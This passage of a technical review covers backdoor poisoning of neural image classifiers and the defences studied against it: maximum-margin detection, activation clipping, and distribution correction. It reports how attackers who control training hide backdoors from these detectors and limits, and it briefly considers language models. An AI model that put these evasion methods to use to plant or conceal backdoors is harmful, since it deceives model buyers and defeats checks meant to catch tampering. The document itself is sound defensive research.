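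The inequality also holds for ordinary differences between classes. A clean image of the target class has $f > \tau$, so replacing a source-class image with a target-class one also changes the score by more than $2\tau$. A backdoor differs in that one small, fixed change has this effect on many different images. The claim that the target class has the largest maximum margin rests on experiments. The inequality does not prove it, because it sets a minimum for the trigger's effect but no upper limit on the margins of the other classes.

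### Three ways to carry the signal

A toy network shows how a trigger can have the same effect with or without a large activation. Suppose the source class's logit is 6 for a certain image, whether or not the trigger is present. One unit responds to the trigger and feeds the target class's logit with a weight of 1.5. Its activation is at most 2 on clean images and reaches 8 when the trigger is present. The target class's logit is therefore at most 3 on a clean image but 12 on a triggered one, which changes the prediction. If a defender limits the unit's activation to 2, the target class's logit cannot exceed 3, so the network predicts the source class again. Clean images are unaffected because their activations never exceed the limit.

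The response could instead be spread over ten units, each with a weight of 0.5. On the clean image each unit has an activation of 1, and the trigger raises it to 2. The target class's logit rises from 5 to 10, which again exceeds 6, and limiting activations to 2 changes nothing. A limit of 1.1 would lower the logit to 5.5, but it would also reduce these units' activations on any clean image that produces values between 1.1 and 2.

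The extra strength can also lie in the weights. In the earlier *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) also reasoned that units detecting the trigger must overcome those that recognise the source class, but they concluded that the trigger units would have unusually large weights. Their example network has three ReLU units. Two respond to real features and have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, while the third responds only to the trigger. With 3,072 real features, about as many as there are numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, their formula can require an outgoing weight above 166 for the third unit. That unit's activation is then about 0.0003, compared with about 0.05 for a unit that recognises a real class.

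| Toy network | Outgoing weight | Activation per unit, clean → triggered | Target logit, clean → triggered | Triggered target logit with a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, large activation | 1.5 | 2 → 8 | 3 → 12 | 3 |
| Ten units, small activations | 0.5 | 1 → 2 | 5 → 10 | 10 |
| One unit, large weight | 6 | 0.5 → 2 | 3 → 12 | 12 |

The weight in Chan and Ong's example is so large partly because they gave the third unit a tiny incoming weight. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every output unchanged. The size of an activation therefore means little unless it is compared with the same unit's activations on clean images. In the last row of the table, limiting the unit's activation to 0.5 would stop the backdoor if the unit's activation never exceeded 0.5 on clean images.

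### How the maximum-margin detector works

Wang and colleagues turned the overfitting account into a test called MM-BD, short for maximum-margin backdoor detection. It examines a finished classifier as follows:

1. For each class, a program starts from an image of random pixels and adjusts them by gradient ascent to increase that class's margin. The pixel values stay within their permitted range, and the network's weights do not change.
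2. The program repeats the search from 30 random starting images and keeps the largest margin it finds for each class.
3. It sets aside the class with the largest value, $r_{\max}$, and fits a Gamma distribution (a family of curves for positive numbers) to the values of the other classes.
4. It calculates a p-value, $p = 1 - H(r_{\max})^{K-1}$. $K$ is the number of classes, and $H(r)$ is the probability, under the fitted distribution, that a class has a maximum margin below $r$.
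5. If $p$ is below 0.05, it reports a backdoor and names the class with the largest margin as the target class.

The power of $K-1$ is needed because the largest of several values tends to be high by chance. With ten classes, a margin higher than 99 per cent of the fitted distribution gives $p = 1 - 0.99^9$, or about 0.086, which is too high to raise the alarm. A margin higher than 99.9 per cent gives about 0.009 and raises the alarm.

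The defender needs the network's weights, but no training data, clean images or assumptions about the trigger's form. The test took 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 308 seconds for Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger.

Searching for a large logit instead of a large margin is simpler but causes false alarms. In a clean network trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, images that maximised the logit for "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", presumably because the objects look alike, so the margin for "plunger" was small. If many classes have such lookalikes, a class without one appears abnormal.

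The same kind of search gave some evidence that a backdoor lowers the other classes' logits. The researchers maximised the logit for "deer" in one network with a backdoor for that class and in one clean network. The other logits were much lower in the poisoned network than in the clean one, although the search was not set up to reduce them.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The main experiments used four image datasets and five triggers: a multicoloured patch like the one in BadNets, a single-colour patch, a faintly blended patch, one brightened pixel, and a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image. The researchers generally trained 30 networks for each attack and 30 clean ones for each dataset, but only 10 of each for TinyImageNet. They planted every backdoor by poisoning the training data. A detection counted only if MM-BD also identified the correct target class.

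| Dataset | Classes | Network | Backdoors detected, by attack | False alarms on clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 77–100% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | VGG-16 | 90–100% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | ResNet-34 | 90% | 0% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | MobileNet | 73–100% | 10% |

The CIFAR-100 row leaves out the chessboard trigger. In a separate set of ten networks, MM-BD found that backdoor in only six.

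A threshold of 0.05 should produce false alarms for about 5 per cent of clean networks, but the rate on CIFAR-10 was 13 per cent. With ten classes, the program can fit the distribution to only nine values. A stricter threshold of 0.005 eliminated the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but lowered the detection rate from 91 to 82 per cent. Neural Cleanse raised false alarms on 43 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 networks.

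Weak backdoors were harder to find. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, detection rose together with the amount of poison and the attack success rate:

| Poison fraction | Attack success rate | Networks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

This fits the overfitting account, in which more repetition produces a more abnormal margin. It also means a backdoor that works two-thirds of the time has a fair chance of going undetected.

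Large margins can also occur without a backdoor. When one class has far more training images than the others, a network trained on clean data can become overconfident about that class, and MM-BD then raises a false alarm. Poisoning also enlarges the target class, which might have explained the results. To check, the researchers poisoned a dataset in which every class had 4,000 examples, including the poisoned ones, and the p-value was still below one in a million.

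The test assumes that most classes are not targets. If the attacker makes every class the target for some other class, no margin stands out from the rest. The maximum margins of ten such networks still barely overlapped with those of ten clean networks, but a defender would need clean networks or other outside knowledge to set the threshold.

Outside images, MM-BD correctly judged all 20 speech-recognition networks, half of which were poisoned. It was less reliable on point clouds, which are three-dimensional scans, where it found seven of ten backdoors and raised two false alarms on ten clean networks. Text is also difficult because gradient ascent works by small adjustments, and words can't be adjusted by small amounts. The researchers suggest other search methods for such data but did not test them.

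### Backdoors without an unusual margin

An attacker who controls training can hide the large margin. Wang and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning a poisoned network with a penalty on the target class's maximum margin. With a strong enough penalty, MM-BD no longer detected the backdoor, although clean accuracy and the attack success rate fell somewhat.

A more elaborate attack lowered the target class's maximum margin and raised those of the other classes. The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 88.75 per cent and an attack success rate of 96 per cent. Its p-value was 0.34, well above the level that would have flagged it as backdoored. One pass through the training data took 642 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 35 minutes for all 60 passes of ordinary training. That is slow, but it would hardly deter a determined attacker. The attack requires changing the loss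 that the training program minimises, so someone who can only insert examples into another developer's dataset could not carry it out.

A network can also have an outsized margin without a backdoor. The researchers trained a clean network with a reward for a large maximum margin on trucks. It classified 91.4 per cent of test images correctly and had no backdoor, but MM-BD flagged it with near certainty. Ordinary data poisoning often produces an outsized margin, but either can occur without the other.

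### Measured activations

In a convolutional network, a small filter scans the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. When Wang and colleagues later worked on limiting activations, they plotted the largest activation in each feature map for clean and triggered images. The BadNets patch strongly inflated the activations, while the chessboard trigger raised them only slightly above those for clean images. Some feature maps had large activations for both clean and triggered images, so the units that responded to the trigger were not entirely separate from those that responded to clean images.

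The chessboard brightens every second pixel by 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, while the one-pixel trigger brightens a single pixel by 75. The two triggers differ in how concentrated they are, but they are almost the same size in a CIFAR-10 image, at 0.46 and 0.51, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes when pixel values run from 0 to 1. In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues suggest that a network detects the chessboard through moderate changes in many units, as in the toy network with ten trigger units. This would explain why their limits on activations stopped the one-pixel backdoor but not the chessboard.

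MM-BD nevertheless detected 87 to 90 per cent of the chessboard backdoors on CIFAR-10. Many small contributions can therefore add up to an unusually large margin, even when no individual unit has an unusually large activation.

Wang and colleagues also poisoned a ResNet-18 in which they had replaced every ReLU with a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs. The BadNets trigger produced unusually large activations in the first convolutional layer, both positive and negative. Because of the slope, an activation of −1 requires a weighted sum of −10. The attack success rate was 99.98 per cent, compared with an average of 99.41 per cent for the same kind of trigger in ReLU networks. Both functions are unbounded above, so the comparison does not show what effect an upper bound would have had during training.

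In another test, the researchers gave the attacker full control of training and penalised triggered images whose activations exceeded limits fitted to clean images. The attack success rate stayed at 100 per cent at every penalty strength, but clean accuracy fell from 90 per cent with the weakest penalty to 78 per cent with the strongest. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor still worked on 53 per cent of triggered images after the researchers clipped the activations. Large activations seem to be the easiest way for this network to learn the backdoor without losing accuracy, but not the only way.

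### Shifted activations

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, describe a broader effect that does not depend on the size of the activations. A trigger pushes a poisoned network's activations in a similar direction on different images, so the whole distribution of a unit's activations shifts. They recorded a unit in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 on the same CIFAR-10 images with and without a BadNets trigger. The two distributions clearly differed in a poisoned network but nearly coincided in a clean one, so the shift came from what the poisoned network had learned and not from the trigger alone.

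They then tested whether reversing the shift would restore the right answers. They estimated the trigger with an existing detector and added it to a small set of clean images. Without changing the trained weights, they adjusted the stored means and spreads in the batch normalisation layers until the activations for the images with the trigger matched those for clean ones. They used the corrected network only to recheck inputs that the original network had assigned to the suspected target class.

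| Trigger | Attack success rate, before → after | Triggered images assigned to their true class, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95.7% → 1.4% | 4.0% → 88.4% |
| Chessboard | 96.9% → 1.3% | 2.9% → 87.9% |
| Blended cartoon image | 97.3% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 62.5% |
| Wave pattern | 99.9% → 1.6% | 0.1% → 33.6% |

The chessboard result is the most informative. That backdoor survived a ceiling on activations but failed when the researchers reversed the shift, although their chessboard was slightly fainter, at 2 instead of 3 per pixel. This is stronger evidence than the plots of activations because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect on the predictions.

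The correction only partly worked against the wave pattern. Afterward, the network assigned few triggered images to the target class, but it still misclassified two-thirds of all triggered images. The estimate of the trigger may have been inaccurate, or matching each unit's distribution separately may not restore the relationships between units that correct classification depends on.

Li and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified network with two classes, bell-shaped data, and one hidden layer with batch normalisation, fewer triggered inputs are assigned to their source class as more of the shift remains. The theorem requires an error rate below one half on each clean class, an attack success rate above one half, and triggered inputs that vary no more than clean ones. The hidden units use a linear activation function, which passes on the weighted sum. The theorem therefore explains how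 a shifted signal can change a prediction, but it provides no comparison between bounded and unbounded activation functions.

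## Limiting activations after training

If a backdoor relies on a few unusually large activations, a defender can weaken it by setting an upper limit on each unit's activation. Activation clipping replaces each activation $h$ with $\min(h, z)$, where $z$ is the unit's limit. It leaves the trained weights and any activation below its limit unchanged.

The method is meant for someone who has bought or downloaded a classifier and has no access to its training data. This defender needs the network and a small set of trusted examples, called a clean set, but does not need to know what the trigger looks like, which class it targets, or whether the network has a backdoor.

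### Learning the limits

The simplest approach is to set every unit's limit by the same rule, such as its average activation on clean images plus a fixed number of standard deviations. Cheng, Shen and colleagues tested this in *UNIT* (2024) on a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor triggered by a sunshine effect over the whole picture. With limits 3.5 standard deviations above the average, clean accuracy was about 90 per cent, but the attack still succeeded 20 per cent of the time. With limits at 1.5 standard deviations, the attack success rate fell to 4 per cent, but clean accuracy also fell, to 40 per cent.

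Setting every limit by a single rule works poorly because units differ in how much they contribute to the backdoor and to ordinary classification. Researchers therefore use gradient descent to learn each limit separately while keeping the weights fixed. In a convolutional layer, all the units in a feature map usually share one limit because they apply the same filter to different parts of the image.

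Wang and colleagues introduced a version called MM-BM (maximum-margin backdoor mitigation), which minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|K}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c}\big(\bar f_c(x)-f_c(x)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_l\|z_l\|$$

Here $D$ is the clean set, $K$ is the number of classes, and $z_l$ is the list of limits in layer $l$. The logit of class $c$ is $f_c(x)$ in the original network and $\bar f_c(x)$ in the clipped one. The first term penalises changes to the logits of clean images, and the second penalises high limits. The limits start so high that they have no effect. The program increases $\lambda$ to tighten them while the clipped network classifies at least 95 per cent of the clean set correctly, and reduces $\lambda$ when accuracy drops below that level.

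The researchers preserved the logits because training on the correct labels would push the correct logit even higher, which could cause overfitting with so few images.

In their main test, they used 20 clean images per class and limited activations in only three arbitrarily chosen convolutional layers. For a BadNets patch that worked on images from every other class, the attack success rate fell from 99.9 to 1.8 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. The repair took about 25 seconds. The chessboard backdoor, which relies on small changes in many units, still succeeded on 99.5 per cent of triggered images.

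### Reducing the maximum margin

The chessboard backdoor does still give its target class an unusually large margin. Wang and colleagues therefore developed MMAC (maximum-margin activation clipping), which penalises large margins instead of high limits:

$$\frac{1}{|D|K}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c}\big(\bar f_c(x)-f_c(x)\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_{x_{jc}}\Big[\bar f_c(x_{jc})-\max_{k\neq c}\bar f_k(x_{jc})\Big]$$

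The first term is the same as before. The second is the average of the largest margins the program can find for each class, using $J$ separate searches per class. For CIFAR-10, $J$ was 50.

The program first holds the limits fixed and searches for images with large margins, as the MM-BD detector does. It then holds those images fixed and adjusts the limits by gradient descent to reduce the margins while keeping the clean logits nearly unchanged. New limits can create large margins for other images, so the program repeats the search at intervals. Because of these searches, MMAC takes 274 seconds for a ResNet-18, about ten times as long as MM-BM.

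The researchers use the approximation from the $2\tau$ inequality, in which the trigger's effect on the score depends on the gradient, to explain why this can stop a backdoor. A unit that has reached its limit has a slope of zero, so clipping can shrink the gradient until the trigger no longer overcomes the source class's lead. The calculation does not guarantee that the gradient will shrink enough.

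### Comparing two networks on each input

MMDF (maximum-margin defence framework) keeps both the original network and the version that MMAC clipped. For each input, it calculates how much clipping reduces the margin of the class that the original network chose. The margin should fall sharply if the image contains a trigger and barely change if the image is clean.

Wang and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the falls on the clean set to decide what counts as a sharp fall. MMDF flags an input if a fall that large would have a probability below 0.5 per cent under this curve. It keeps the original network's answer for inputs it does not flag. For flagged inputs, the user can refuse to answer or take the clipped network's best answer other than the class the original network chose.

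### Results on CIFAR-10

The researchers tested all three methods with 50 clean images per class, or 500 in total. (One version of their results table lists the clean set as 50 images, but the text specifies 50 per class.) The table shows average attack success rates and, in the last column, how often MMDF restored the true class.

| Trigger | No defence | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF | True class restored by MMDF |
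|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 86.0% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 86.9% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 96.3% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 85.0% |
| Different trigger for each image | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 80.8% |
| Clean-label patch | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.01% | 86.8% |
| Chessboard | 99.3% | 81.8% | 26.2% | 0.5% | 67.4% |

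MMAC's advantage over MM-BM comes almost entirely from the chessboard and the warped images. MMAC's chessboard average of 26.2 per cent has a standard deviation of 36.5 points, so the method must have nearly removed the backdoor from some networks and left it largely working in others.

Attacks have very low success rates against MMDF partly because it excludes the original answer. Once MMDF flags a triggered image, it cannot output the attacker's target class, whether or not the clipped network classifies the image correctly. With the chessboard trigger, MMDF assigned about a third of the triggered images to a wrong class, though rarely the attacker's. I-BAU, an earlier method that fine-tunes the weights, restored the true class for 84.6 per cent of the chessboard images, using twice as many clean images. It did much worse against the clean-label patch, which still succeeded 35.6 per cent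 of the time.

### The accuracy cost

Defenders may apply clipping without knowing whether a network has a backdoor, so its effect on unpoisoned networks also matters. On CIFAR-10, MM-BM lowered their accuracy from 91.4 to 88.7 per cent, MMAC to 87.5 per cent and MMDF to 89.0 per cent. MMAC increased the number of errors by about 45 per cent.

This loss of accuracy depends partly on a threshold that the defender can choose. MMAC's program tightens the limits as long as the clipped network still correctly classifies 95 per cent of the clean images that the original network got right. The same ratio on test images would give an accuracy of 86.8 per cent, close to the measured 87.5. Requiring higher accuracy would probably mean looser limits and a more successful attack.

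MMDF loses accuracy on clean images through false alarms. When it flags a clean image that the network classified correctly, it rules out the right answer and creates an error. A loss of 2.4 points therefore means it flagged at least 2.4 per cent of clean images, nearly five times the intended 0.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a small clean set cannot give a very accurate curve.

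Clipping can also improve accuracy when a network has overfitted for reasons other than poisoning, such as class imbalance. Wang and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They learned limits that minimised the loss on a small balanced set, with the same penalty on large margins. Test accuracy rose from 73.4 to 81.0 per cent. Without the penalty it still reached 80.1 per cent, so most of the gain came from fitting the limits to balanced data. On a network trained with balanced classes, the method changed accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

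### Other datasets and leaky ReLU

On three other image datasets, Wang and colleagues used only five clean images per class. MMAC reduced the success rate of the BadNets patch from at least 97 per cent to 4.0 per cent on CIFAR-100, 1.7 per cent on TinyImageNet and 0.1 per cent on the GTSRB traffic signs. Its results against the chessboard trigger were again mixed, with average attack success rates of 26.6 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 19.1 per cent on GTSRB. MMDF reduced these to 6.9 and 18.0 per cent.

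Unpoisoned networks lost about one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and half a point on TinyImageNet. On GTSRB, however, MMAC lowered accuracy from 94.9 to 90.1 per cent, nearly doubling the number of misread signs.

Attacks that worked only on images from one source class were harder to repair. With the chessboard trigger, they still succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time after MMAC and 4.6 per cent after MMDF.

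Leaky ReLU is unbounded below, so a network that uses it needs lower limits on its activations as well as upper ones. On a poisoned leaky ReLU network with a clean accuracy of 92.0 per cent, MMAC reduced the attack success rate to 4.8 per cent and clean accuracy to 87.2 per cent. MMDF reduced the attack success rate to 0.01 per cent and clean accuracy to 90.1 per cent.

### UNIT

Cheng and colleagues, a separate group based mainly at Purdue University, also found that triggers inflate activations. They studied networks poisoned by 11 different attacks and, in each one, the units that mattered most for triggered images had much larger activations on those images than on clean ones. They found no such difference when they applied the same procedure to an unpoisoned network, so the way they chose the units does not alone explain the result.

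The repair method UNIT starts by limiting each unit's activation to four standard deviations above its average on clean images. It then adjusts these limits to minimise the classification loss on clean images plus a penalty on the sum of the limits. After each step, it checks accuracy on held-out clean images. It doubles the penalty if accuracy has fallen by no more than two points and halves it otherwise. The process takes about 20 seconds.

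UNIT needs more clean data than Wang and colleagues' methods. Its main experiments used 5 per cent of CIFAR-10's training set, or 2,500 images. Across 14 attacks, the average success rate fell from 98.4 to 3.2 per cent, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94.3 to 91.8 per cent. Several of the attacks used triggers that cover the whole picture, such as faint reflections and stripes, but none used the chessboard. With only 50 clean images, the average success rate was 8.4 per cent and clean accuracy was 87.6 per cent.

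Cheng and colleagues also poisoned networks with different activation functions, using the BadNets trigger each time:

| Activation function | Attack success rate, before → after UNIT | Clean accuracy, before → after UNIT |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% → 0.8% | 94.8% → 92.5% |
| Leaky ReLU | 100% → 1.0% | 94.2% → 92.0% |
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 99.97% → 1.6% | 88.1% → 87.2% |
| Sigmoid | 99.8% → 5.3% | 80.4% → 77.6% |
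| Tanh | 99.98% → 6.0% | 91.0% → 88.1% |

The sigmoid and tanh networks learned the backdoor almost perfectly even though their activations cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound on the activation function is not enough to prevent a backdoor. The limits that UNIT learns are more useful because they depend on how each unit responds to clean images. UNIT was somewhat less effective at repairing these two networks, perhaps because it sets only upper limits, and a trigger can also push a tanh unit towards −1 or a sigmoid unit towards 0. All these networks learned the backdoor when 10 per cent of the data was poisoned, so the results do not show whether a ReLU network could learn it from fewer poisoned examples.

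### Removing sensitive channels

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) describes a related repair that needs no clean images. It estimates the sensitivity of each channel, which is a filter together with the feature map it produces. Sensitivity is measured by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a channel's output can change relative to a change in its input. The method calculates an upper bound on this constant directly from the weights and removes channels whose bound is abnormally high, which takes 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

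The idea fits the earlier result that a small trigger can work only if the network's score changes steeply in the trigger's direction. But *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) criticises the method for ignoring the data, which help show how a backdoor behaves. The measure is also easy to manipulate in principle. Scaling down a ReLU channel's incoming weights and bias, and scaling up its outgoing weights by the same factor, makes the channel look less sensitive without changing the network's outputs. An attacker who supplies the finished model could do this, but one who can only add training examples could not.

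Removing a channel also removes whatever it contributed to clean accuracy. Cheng and colleagues argue that some attacks hide the backdoor in units the network also needs for ordinary images. Clipping can preserve such a unit's normal responses and remove only the activation above their range.

### An outside test of MM-BM

In *PAD-FT*, Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) compared MM-BM with their own method. On CIFAR-10, with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, they got much weaker results from MM-BM than its inventors did.

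| Dataset and trigger | Attack success rate, before → after MM-BM | Clean accuracy, before → after MM-BM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 93.8% → 28.1% | 91.8% → 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blended image | 99.8% → 29.1% | 93.7% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 96.9% → 20.2% | 90.6% → 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets patch | 86.0% → 0.2% | 67.2% → 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, blended image | 99.4% → 0.5% | 69.4% → 60.1% |
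| CIFAR-100, warping | 100% → 0.7% | 71.1% → 58.3% |

On CIFAR-100, clipping stopped the attacks but lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. Wang and colleagues had reported a loss of only about one point on the same dataset for the BadNets patch.

The amount of poison may explain part of the difference on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues used 5 per cent poison and found attack success rates of 10 to 13 per cent after the repair, while Wang and colleagues planted their BadNets backdoors with only 1 per cent. But UNIT reduced a BadNets attack's success rate to 0.8 per cent with 10 per cent poison, so heavy poisoning does not always defeat clipping. The network and training settings also differed. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had little reason to tune MM-BM carefully, but their results are still a reason not to rely on the inventors' figures alone.

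Their own method learns the limits from 2,500 training images that the poisoned network fits especially well, on the assumption that most of them are clean. With clipping alone, attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were almost the same as with MM-BM. Fine-tuning the last layer as well reduced them to between 6.6 and 8.9 per cent, so clipping alone had left much of the backdoor in place.

### Attacks that evade the limits

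An attacker can hide a large margin without hiding the large activations that produce it. When Wang and colleagues applied MM-BM to networks they had fine-tuned to reduce the target class's maximum margin, the average attack success rate fell to 2.3 per cent.

The chessboard attack gets past MM-BM's limits without any control over training, but it needs more poisoned images. The researchers chose the number for each trigger to ensure a high success rate, using 2,000 for the chessboard and 500 for the BadNets patch. An attacker who expects clipping may therefore have to plant several times as many images.

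An attacker who controls training can target the limits directly. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who penalised activations above MMAC's limits and re-estimated those limits as the network changed. This attacker knew the defence in full and had the defender's clean set.

| Strength of the penalty | Clean accuracy before repair | Attack success rate after MMAC | Attack success rate after MMDF |
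|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 88.7% | 15.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 39.4% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 53.1% | 2.3% |

The researchers emphasise that accuracy falls at the strongest settings, which would make a buyer suspicious. At a strength of 1, though, the network loses only about three points of accuracy, and the backdoor still works on roughly one triggered image in six. MMDF remained much more effective, but the attack did not directly target the change in margin that MMDF measures. An attacker who trained the network to keep that change small might do better.

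Cheng and colleagues tried a similar attack on UNIT, penalising differences between the activations for clean and triggered images. The strongest penalty made the measured difference about 70 times smaller, yet UNIT reduced the attack success rate from 100 to 0.9 per cent. This was probably an easier test than the one used on MMAC. The penalty combined the differences across all the units, so the total could be small even if a few units still stood out. The attacker also did not train the network against UNIT's actual limits.

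UNIT was less effective against some other attacks. Adap-Blend, which makes the network's internal responses to clean and poisoned images more similar, succeeded 15.0 per cent of the time after the repair. With 500 clean images instead of 2,500, the success rate rose to 47.6 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also concede that UNIT does not work well enough against two recent clean-label attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT. They suggest that the two attacks change the activations too subtly for UNIT to separate clean inputs from triggered ones.

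### Transformers and language models

Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT on one transformer, an image classifier fine-tuned on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Limiting the activations in its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image, reduced the attack success rate from 100 to 5.8 per cent and clean accuracy from 98.4 to 95.2 per cent. They tested only the BadNets trigger, which is among the easiest to remove by clipping.

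None of the clipping experiments by Wang, Cheng, Xu and their colleagues involved a language model. MMAC would be difficult to apply to one because it relies on the same gradient search as MM-BD, and that search does not suit text. MM-BM and UNIT avoid the search, so in principle a defender could fit their limits using clean text. But the clean text would have to represent far more varied behaviour than sorting pictures into ten classes. Ge, Yang and Nie capped the activation function in small trained language models, which increased prediction loss somewhat, but they did not test for backdoors.

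## Whether unbounded activations cause the weakness

Cheng and colleagues poisoned sigmoid and tanh networks, and these learned the backdoor almost perfectly, so an upper limit on activations does not make a network immune. Such a limit could still make backdoors harder to learn, for instance by increasing the number of poisoned examples needed.

The argument for blaming ReLU is that backdoors inflate activations, which requires a function with no upper limit, and that limiting the activations removes the backdoor. On this view, unbounded functions make networks easier to corrupt. Experiments show, at least for many triggers, that backdoors inflate activations and that limiting the activations removes the backdoor. The claim that a backdoor needs an unbounded function is the weak point of the argument.

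### Large activations are common but not necessary

The Pennsylvania State University group and Cheng and colleagues measured inflated activations, though the chessboard trigger raised them only slightly. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, found inflation in three more image classifiers. In their main example, the units that held the backdoor received mostly positive sums only when the trigger was present. They trained that network with a method that confines the backdoor to certain units, which may have exaggerated the effect.

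They also simulated an attacker who controls training and penalises any difference between an image's activations with and without the trigger. With the strongest penalty, the attack success rate was still 99.98 per cent, and clean accuracy was 88.7 per cent, compared with 90.1 per cent with the weakest. They don't report how much the differences shrank, so this result is only suggestive. But a backdoor also survived a penalty on large activations in the Pennsylvania State University group's own test. Ordinary training tends to produce large activations when it learns a backdoor, but a backdoor can work without them.

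### A bounded network can compute the same function

The trigger unit in the earlier toy network output 8, which a tanh unit cannot do. But dividing the trigger unit's incoming weights and bias by 8 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 8 lowers its activation to 1 without changing the logits. A ReLU6 unit would then behave identically.

The same trick works for a whole network. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so every unit in a trained ReLU network has a maximum activation, $M$, over all possible images. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by $6/M$, and its outgoing weights by $M/6$, brings it within the range of ReLU6 without changing any output. In a plain layered network, repeating this for every unit produces a ReLU6 network that gives the same logits for every possible image, including those with a trigger. Any protection ReLU6 offers must therefore come from changing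 which weights training produces.

A bound could well affect training. A smaller activation produces a smaller change in the weights at each step, and regularisation makes large outgoing weights costly. Suppose that a trigger sends a signal of 1 to some hidden units, which must together add 12 to the target class's logit, and that the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. The cheapest ways to do this are:

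| Units that respond to the trigger | Activation of each | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU unit | 3.5 | 24 |
| Twelve ReLU units | 1 | 24 |
| One tanh unit | 0.99 | 154 |
| Twelve tanh units | 0.76 | 33 |

With ReLU, the penalty is the same whether one unit carries the signal or twelve share it. With tanh, the penalty is very large for a single unit but only a little larger than ReLU's for twelve. A bounded function may therefore affect where a network stores a backdoor more than whether it learns one. That could even hurt the defender, because clipping is least reliable at removing backdoors spread over many units.

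### What clipping can and cannot show

Clipping changes a network after its weights have adapted to unlimited activations. If the limit had been there from the start, training could have compensated with larger weights or more units. Ge, Yang and Nie's language models likewise performed better with a limit from the start than with one added afterwards.

A defender sets each clipping limit from one unit's behaviour on clean images, while ReLU6 caps every unit at 6. A trigger that raises a unit's activation from 0.5 to 2 may therefore exceed the clipping limit while staying well below the ReLU6 cap. If clipping disables a backdoor in an already trained network, that backdoor depended on abnormal activations, but a network trained with a bounded function might still have learned it.

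### The missing comparison

To test this directly, researchers could train pairs of networks that differ only in whether the activation function has a ceiling. The two networks in each pair would share the same architecture, starting weights, poisoned examples and order of training data. The researchers would repeat the training at many poison fractions and with several random starts, then compare how much poison each network needs to reach a given attack success rate, such as 50 per cent. They would also have to tune the learning rate for each function and compare clean accuracy, because a poorly trained network will also learn the backdoor poorly.

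Using four kinds of function would separate the effect of a ceiling from that of the function's shape:

| | Upper limit | No upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Made of straight pieces | ReLU6 | ReLU, leaky ReLU |
| Smooth | Sigmoid, tanh | Softplus, GELU |

If inflation is the reason ReLU networks are vulnerable, a ceiling on activations should raise the amount of poison needed for a small patch more than for the chessboard. If the curves with and without the ceiling coincide for both triggers, the ceiling doesn't affect how much poison is needed.

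There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. Cheng and colleagues tested sigmoid and tanh, but only with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, and every network learned the backdoor at that level. Wang, Ding and colleagues compared ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus, ELU and tanhshrink, none of which has an upper limit. Attack success rates ranged from 99.76 to 100 per cent. In a separate test, their ReLU network learned the backdoor perfectly with 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, so a useful comparison would have to use less poison than that.

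*APEX* (2026) also compares ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU, which are again all unbounded above. With each of them, adding noise to the activations of poisoned networks made the networks predict the target class almost every time. Seddik and Seddik's quadratic neuron also provides no bounded case for comparison, since both of its versions are unbounded.

### Spare capacity to memorise

Other explanations of backdoors make no use of a missing ceiling. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, attribute the weakness to a model's ability to memorise things that have nothing to do with its task. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, and the second is zero in all clean data. The correct rule is to answer "positive" if the first input is above zero. A classifier with the score

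$$x_1 + 2x_2$$

follows this rule on all clean data. But if an attacker sets the second input to 1, the example (−1, 0), which scores −1, becomes (−1, 1) and scores 1. The clean data never use the second weight, so poisoned examples can set it freely. This classifier has no hidden units and therefore no activation functions.

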